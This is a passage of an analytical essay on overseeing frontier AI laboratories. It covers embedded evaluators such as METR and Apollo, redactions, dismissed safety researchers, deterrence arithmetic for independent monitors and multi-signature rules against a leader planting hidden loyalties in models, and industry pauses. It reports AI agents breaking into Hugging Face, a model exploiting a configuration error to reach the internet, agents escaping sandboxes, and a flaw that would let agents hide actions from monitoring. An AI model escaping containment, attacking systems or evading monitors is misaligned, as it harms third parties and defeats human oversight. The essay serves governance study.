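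Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, does the work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly object to these without revealing the redacted material. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic is also encouraging its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues.

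Other evaluators at Anthropic get less access. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports, needs approval to publish. Evaluators with intermediate access will see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

In September OpenAI published seven principles for safety assessors, one of which gives the company time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November it announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will check whether models could covertly work against their developers, and METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment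 tests, and Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo's terms are the best known. A team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. According to Apollo's summary, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

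OpenAI also decides whom Apollo may talk to. If an employee not on the approved list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

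Suppose an engineer at OpenAI notices that somebody has trained an unreleased model to favour the chief executive. If she contacts Apollo and isn't on its list of approved contacts, the company will hear about it before she can explain why she got in touch. At Anthropic she could tell a METR researcher over lunch, and he could look for evidence and publish a finding. The General Electric engineers who exposed the sleeping operators at Peach Bottom worked beside them every shift, and would very likely have learned less through a list of approved contacts.

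Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with voluntarily choosing credible partners, but argues that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. That is correct on the published terms. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI acknowledged METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but the limits listed in the article mostly come from OpenAI and the assessors.

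Anthropic compares METR's staff to the inspectors whom regulators station inside large banks. Those inspectors come from an agency with legal powers over the bank, so the bank can't remove them, but no law requires either laboratory to invite its evaluators back.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit, to investigate. OpenAI let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, examine internal records of the attack. They had two days on site at first, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all.

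The material was far too much for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said were much less reliable than human researchers and had much worse judgement. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. METR refused payment, but the analysis used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The credits paid for a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack.

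METR's report in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The public learned a great deal from three outsiders in six days, and OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them. But they were studying agents that had left extensive records, and OpenAI's leaders also wanted to know what had gone wrong.

An investigation of those leaders would lack both advantages. Its tools might also be compromised. If a chief executive had planted a hidden loyalty in a family of models, investigators who used one of those models to search the records might miss the evidence they were looking for. They could use a rival's model, but the laboratory would have to let its secrets pass through the rival's system, unless the rival let the investigators run the model on isolated computers.

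METR also saw only the incident OpenAI showed it. ITPro reports that the revelations about the Hugging Face attack led to admissions of similar failures, including a breach of an Australian government website. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who sued OpenAI in November, said the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI has yet to answer that claim in court. If Bonta is roughly right, outsiders had examined only a small part of what the company knew about its models.

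### When readers cannot check the checker

METR spent much longer, 11 weeks between August and October 2026, on a separate study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its team reviewed internal data, including test results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

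METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether the conclusions depended on it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining what drove the speedup would help other companies go faster and increase the risks.

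That argument is reasonable, and it would apply to almost any detail of how a laboratory builds its models. A chief executive with something to hide would also use it. An outsider who can't see the redacted passage can't tell whether the redaction is honest, so much depends on whether METR would object to a dishonest one.

METR's reviews of Anthropic are an encouraging sign that outsiders can see what a laboratory's leaders do. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and its questions too crude. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. It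 also said that Anthropic's public report understated how fast its AI development was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic let METR publish the review even though it was about to sell shares to the public.

These disagreements were about the company's forecasts and tests. An evaluator who accused the chief executive of a crime would risk much more.

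### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak had been METR's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable. Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on written arguments that its systems are safe.

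Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he had lost its trust because of how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job", in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked trade secrets. He denied leaking any, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

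Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that an executive had given Wang access to the executive's email for recruiting, and that the IT department failed to remove her access when she asked. Wang says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. In a statement carried by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it said an investigation had found clear breaches of its rules on sensitive information, and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It did not say what the further breach was. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, partly because of OpenAI's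 track record.

Nobody outside OpenAI has the evidence to settle the question. A laboratory does need to protect its secrets, and an employee who leaks them to a friendly nonprofit may also leak them to a thief. But OpenAI investigated and judged the three employees itself and kept the findings private, so outsiders can't tell from its statement whether the company was honest.

The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR, but METR was among the four organisations it signed in November. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. If they are right to worry, evaluators may keep their access to the company but learn much less from its staff.

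### Whether evaluators are independent enough

Evaluators are far smaller than the companies they examine. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026). But it raised about $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed private assessors, told NPR that the world has only a few dozen evaluation organisations.

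METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its risk assessments, but it has itself disclosed other ties to AI companies. It accepts free access to models, and has said that this and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. It also shares a research centre with some laboratory staff, and some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company employees.

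Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluation, and that the two companies already ran a joint business group to sell AI to other firms. An open letter from a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory they assess, and Accenture does not meet that standard. Goodfire has a different conflict, since OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire declined, which suggests some independence, but it could still change its mind.

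People also move between the evaluators and the laboratories they assess. Balesni helped found Apollo in 2023 before joining OpenAI, which Apollo now assesses. This is hard to avoid. Robin Bloomfield, a safety engineer who has worked on nuclear power, told NPR that anyone with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for disclosure of conflicts and for cooling-off periods. These rules may deter evaluators who want a job at the company soon, but not those willing to wait.

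An evaluator that relies on a laboratory for free access may be nearly as cautious as one that relies on it for fees. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, says the laboratories "have all the bargaining power". If an evaluator refuses poor terms, it gets no access, and the laboratory can ask somebody else.

### Pooled fees, legal access and protection for staff

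Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that a common fund choose and pay assessors, instead of the companies being assessed. A separate nonprofit would run the fund. Each laboratory would contribute perhaps 0.05 percent of its investment in general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at $10 million to $50 million for a leading company. Assessors would rotate between companies and have a protected channel for reporting interference, and a company that retaliated would face sanctions.

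The accounting firm Arthur Andersen is cited as a warning, because it earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored the signs of fraud it saw. A pooled fund would deal well with that kind of conflict of interest. Anthropic pays Accenture itself, but has said that money for evaluation should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Independent funding does not guarantee access, however, since METR already refuses fees and still needs the laboratories' permission to see anything. Rotating evaluators may also be difficult in such a small field, because each new team would have to learn from scratch how a company works.

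A legal right of access would help more. Kokotajlo wants the law to require outside evaluations and to specify how extensive they must be. The EU's AI Act recommends outside evaluators for large developers but doesn't require them, and California's SB 813 is voluntary. For an apex insider, the right would have to let evaluators choose whom to interview, speak with them privately, and see records of how the leaders use internal models. It should also limit claims of legal privilege. Anthropic's terms with METR exclude privileged material from METR's view, and the company's own lawyers are the first to assert that privilege.

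A court can already order some of this. California's lawsuit should let the state demand internal documents from OpenAI and question its executives under oath, with a judge deciding what they may withhold. But a lawsuit deals with past conduct, and this one started only after the attack had become public. Continuous access would let outsiders find problems sooner, but anyone who can inspect an unreleased model might steal it, and a government that chose the evaluators could use them to spy on a company it disliked.

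Protecting whistleblowers costs much less and gives nobody new access. California's SB 53 forbids a laboratory to punish employees who handle serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. That list does not include private evaluators such as METR. The law defines catastrophic risk in terms of deaths, serious injuries and damage to property, so an engineer who saw a leader quietly gathering power might not be sure that the law protected her.

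Korbak, Wang and Balesni asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Such a statement would help honest employees and make a pretext for dismissal easier to recognise. A state could go further and add licensed evaluators to the list of people to whom staff may safely report.

Even generous protection for whistleblowers helps only if someone sees the wrongdoing. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe a plotter who replaces people with AI systems loyal to him, and METR's study at Anthropic suggests that AI is already doing more of the work of building AI. As that continues, fewer engineers will be able to notice a strange change to a model's training, and a chief executive may need to hide it from only a handful of them.

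## Whether small penalties work when one breach could be final

Even if somebody catches a chief executive misusing a model, the penalty has to matter to him. A fine of a few pennies was enough at Castellón because the farmer would need water and his neighbours' goodwill again the following year. Graduated sanctions work only if everyone else can survive the first offence and can still punish the offender for a later one.

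Opponents of polycentric oversight doubt both assumptions for frontier AI. A leader who uses AI to take over a government also takes over the courts and police that would have punished him, so the heavier penalty for a second offence never comes. A laboratory that pulls far ahead of its rivals may also escape punishment, because it may no longer need their cooperation and can ignore them. As for surviving the first offence, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the entire internet, causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A swarm that obeyed one person could presumably cause as much damage.

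The objection that one breach could be final applies to any system that starts with small penalties, including one run by a single supreme regulator. But a single regulator can switch to heavy penalties more easily, because it doesn't have to persuade anyone else to join in.

### How likely the attempt must be to fail

An invented example shows how much depends on stopping the first attempt. Suppose success is worth 100 to a chief executive, and he loses 50 if somebody stops him in time. If p is the chance that somebody does, the attempt is worth on average

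100(1 − p) − 50p

to him, and he gains nothing by trying once this falls to zero. Writing G for the prize and S for the loss, the condition for deterring him is

p ≥ G/(G + S) = 100/150 = 2/3.

A token penalty does very little to deter him. If S is 5 instead of 50, the chance of stopping him has to be about 95 percent. A mild penalty may also leave him in his job, free to try again. If each attempt has a two-thirds chance of failing, three attempts give him about a 70 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

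If each monitor independently has a 20 percent chance of stopping the attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.59 with four monitors and 0.67 with five. Five monitors are therefore just enough to deter a plot that none of them could deter alone.

In the last two columns of the table, the monitors no longer fail independently, because a shared cause sometimes disables all of them at once. For example, the chief executive might have falsified the logs that every monitor reads, or the monitors might have made a deal with him.

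| Number of monitors | Chance of stopping him if all are independent | If a shared cause disables them all half the time | If it does so one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| 7 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.89 |

If the shared cause operates half the time, p can never exceed 0.5, however many monitors there are, and the plot is always worth trying. If it operates one time in ten, seven monitors are enough. The monitors' independence therefore matters more than their number. A laboratory with five evaluators reading the same logs would gain more from a second, separately kept set of logs than from a sixth evaluator.

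The numbers are made up, and a real plotter may overrate his chances or not care about the risk. But the limit set by a shared cause doesn't depend on the particular numbers.

### When a laboratory outgrows its checkers

A large gap in ability might itself cause safeguards to fail together. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks what would happen if a society gave a limited governing role to an AI far more capable than people. Existing institutions such as central banks know more than the public in their own fields, but the safeguards on them can still work independently of one another. Rost finds that when the gap is radical, the safeguards start to fail together because they all rely on people's ability to understand and judge what the institution is doing.

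Rost's argument is conceptual, and it concerns an AI that governs, not a company that owns one. But those checking a laboratory could face the same problem. A rival, a regulator and a nonprofit might all search a model for a hidden loyalty using tools much weaker than the model. If it can fool one of them, it can probably fool the others. Checks such as counting chips or metering a data centre's electricity don't require anyone to match the model's ability, so they should remain effective for longer.

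American frontier laboratories are now rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Amodei as reported in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an anonymous blog post. But a lead could grow quickly if AI speeds up AI research at one laboratory more than at the rest. A laboratory that is three months ahead and starts improving twice as fast as its rivals will be a year ahead nine months later. It then loses little if the others stop cooperating with it, so the threat of losing their cooperation, which was meant to work among equals, no longer holds it to the agreement.

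### Penalising the preparations

Supporters of overlapping checks can reply that seizing power takes several steps. The leader first has to change a model's training, hide the change, and keep copies where nobody else can switch them off. The board can still dismiss him while he does this. If one monitor has an independent 20 percent chance of catching each of five such steps, the plot fails 67 percent of the time, the same as when five such monitors watch a single step.

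Small penalties make sense again at this stage. A chief executive who uses an unreleased model outside the logged system could lose his access for a month, without anyone having to prove he was planning a coup. If he did it again, the board could remove him.

Preparations for a breach are hard to penalise because they look much like ordinary work. Anthropic recently found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. If somebody had left one of those holes on purpose, it would have been easy to mistake for an accident. It is therefore better to penalise a few plain acts, such as switching off a log, than to try to judge a leader's intentions.

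*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law that would intervene earlier than most existing rules. As Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains, companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and regulators could block either step if the risk was unacceptable. The law would therefore cover even a model that a chief executive never meant to release.

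Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the assessments but doubts they would constrain laboratories much. He thinks almost any laboratory could game them if it wanted to. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 while keeping another of its own.

Under this plan, the regulator would have the power to shut AI down. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI but none to aligning the officials who would hold that power. The objection has some merit. Amodei suggests that an agency such as CAISI, the body within the US Commerce Department that tests models, could set the thresholds for stopping a model. He would also let states pass stricter laws and injured people sue, so the agency would not be the only check. But neither a state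 law nor a lawsuit could easily restart a laboratory that the agency had shut down for political reasons.

### Requiring several signatures

A second reply is to prevent any one person from obtaining the resources for a plot. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of chips and a great deal of data-centre capacity, and laboratories get much of both from other companies. A law could require several parties to approve any very large training run, or any large transfer of chips or cloud capacity. Each party could refuse approval without having the power to give orders.

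The number of signatures matters. Suppose, again for illustration, that each signatory would wrongly refuse a harmless training run 10 percent of the time, and that a plotter has an independent 30 percent chance of deceiving or corrupting each one.

| Rule | Harmless run blocked | Plotter's run approved |
|---|---|---|
| One signatory decides | 10% | 30% |
| Three of five must agree | 0.9% | 16% |
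| All five must agree | 41% | 0.2% |

The three-of-five rule does better than a single signatory on both counts. Requiring unanimity would stop almost every plot, but it would also block two harmless runs in five, and any signatory could demand concessions in exchange for its consent.

Finding five suitable signatories is harder. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) repeats a CNBC report that Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, presumably for computing capacity. That income gives SpaceX a strong reason to sign whatever Anthropic wants, but SpaceX also develops the competing Grok models, which gives it a reason to refuse. A laboratory that owns its data centres could avoid cloud companies. The rule would also have to cover the capacity to run a model, since a leader who already has a dangerous model doesn't need to train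 another.

A chip maker or a government with the only veto could decide which laboratory moves ahead, and would come close to being a new supreme authority. If five signatories had equal votes, none would have that power alone. But a government might be able to pressure every company in its territory at once, and extra monitors do not help when the same pressure can compromise them all. Under the three-of-five rule, a government that controlled three signatories could approve anything, so at least three of the five would have to be independent of it.

 

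### Agreeing on the response in advance

Checkers who wait until a crisis to discuss what to do will lose days. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha proposes that a public authority keep a register of possible emergencies. Laboratories, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. They might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act.

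Mengesha cites experiments based on climate change, in which players must together contribute enough to avoid a disaster. When they don't know how much is enough, contributions collapse, even among players who want to cooperate. Mengesha attributes this to each player becoming less confident that the others will act. Published plans could restore some of that confidence.

Advance agreement also makes a steep penalty more believable. Cloud companies could promise to suspend a laboratory's service on the day an agreed panel confirms that its leaders have disabled the logs. In the invented example, raising the chief executive's loss from 50 to 200 lowers the required chance of stopping him from two-thirds to one-third. Five monitors could just reach one-third even if a shared cause disabled them all half the time. With the same shared cause, no number of monitors could reach the two-thirds required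 at the lower penalty.

Steep penalties also have problems. A leader who faces ruin for his first step has little to lose by taking the last one, so the heaviest penalties should be reserved for later steps. Checkers may hesitate to cut off a company with millions of customers on doubtful evidence. Mengesha warns that false alarms damage credibility, and that companies resist fixed triggers because vague ones leave them more room to bargain. Since laboratories would be among those filing plans, a plotter might read the others' plans and learn whom to disable first.

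Each party would keep its own switch under this scheme, so the authority that ran the register would be unlikely to be a supreme authority. It would have more power if it also handed out rewards, and Mengesha does suggest that good plans could earn lighter regulation or access to public computing.

### How quickly anyone acted in 2026

The fastest outside intervention of 2026 took about a day. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. That Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Trump administration, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Jassy was passing on an Amazon researcher's finding that users could bypass the model's safeguards and might use it for cyberattacks.

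At 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after nearly three weeks.

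In one sense, overlapping checks worked very well here. A business partner noticed a problem, a government acted on it, and the laboratory complied. But it isn't clear that the problem was serious. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the technique exposed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

The commerce secretary signed the order, and Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes its legal basis as novel. Three months earlier, the defence secretary had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label usually reserved for companies linked to foreign adversaries. A government in open dispute with a laboratory was therefore able to take the laboratory's best products off the market with a private letter. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government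 Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, worries that such decisions can add up to a rule without public debate. Courts still provide some restraint, and a federal judge has paused the supply chain label.

The order would have achieved much less against an insider at the top of the company. It restricted access by foreigners, so American executives could apparently have kept using the models internally. Anthropic also switched the models off itself, which a leader seizing power would be very unlikely to do. Amazon found the flaw only because it had access to the model.

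OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September after the company itself discovered that a research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some escaped and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had used. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

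OpenAI appears to have decided on its own when to stop and when to restart. It announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed, so any objection from outsiders would have come too late. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research had reported further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

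No incident prompted Anthropic's pause. Amodei said on 30 November that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if its security was not good enough. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that more than 100 staff are moving to safety work. Anthropic has also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it gets better at detecting misuse. It calls these measures experiments, so it can end them when it likes.

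These two pauses are evidence that leaders will sometimes slow down even when it puts them at some disadvantage, but they are little help in predicting what a leader who doesn't want to slow down would do. Holding back releases may make oversight harder, because the most capable models then exist only inside the company, where outsiders like Amazon's researcher can't test them. Elon Musk thinks research is unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold what they develop from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

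### Slowing every laboratory at once

If all the laboratories slowed down together, none would fall behind the others and the checkers would have more time. Amodei's September essay, which links to a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, proposes this in three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators. Then laboratories in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Only the first step binds Anthropic. Amodei says some of the coordination in the second step is legally difficult and would need government support.

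His November essay also proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build their own successors. For 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model, a laboratory could not use it to develop the next one, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait. This would slow every laboratory down and make it harder for one of them to turn a small lead into an unbeatable one.

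Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from an extremely dangerous system. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks, compared with nearly 18 months for six 90-day waits. Fourteen days is also only ten working days, half the time evaluators say an independent assessment often needs.

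The two-week wait also restricts only some uses of a new model. Anthropic promises not to use the model for research on more capable models during that time, but the promise doesn't stop a plotting leader from using it to plan a campaign or break into a network.

Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the September plan. President Trump, however, rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI, according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The new Democratic-majority Congress may be more willing to pass a law, but Trump could veto it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* (2026). Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and have a bill to ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO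 Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), whereas Amodei considers even a pause "infeasible and undesirable".

In the meantime, a laboratory that slows down alone falls behind the others. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei accepts that voluntary restraint is not enough, because one company that refuses could endanger everybody. Somebody therefore needs the power to stop that company, but a government could use the same power to cripple a rival of the laboratory it prefers. An equal waiting period for every frontier laboratory would be harder to abuse this way than an order to one company, like the letter of 12 June. The capability thresholds in Amodei's plan would leave an agency more discretion than an equal waiting period, and he has not yet proposed figures for them.
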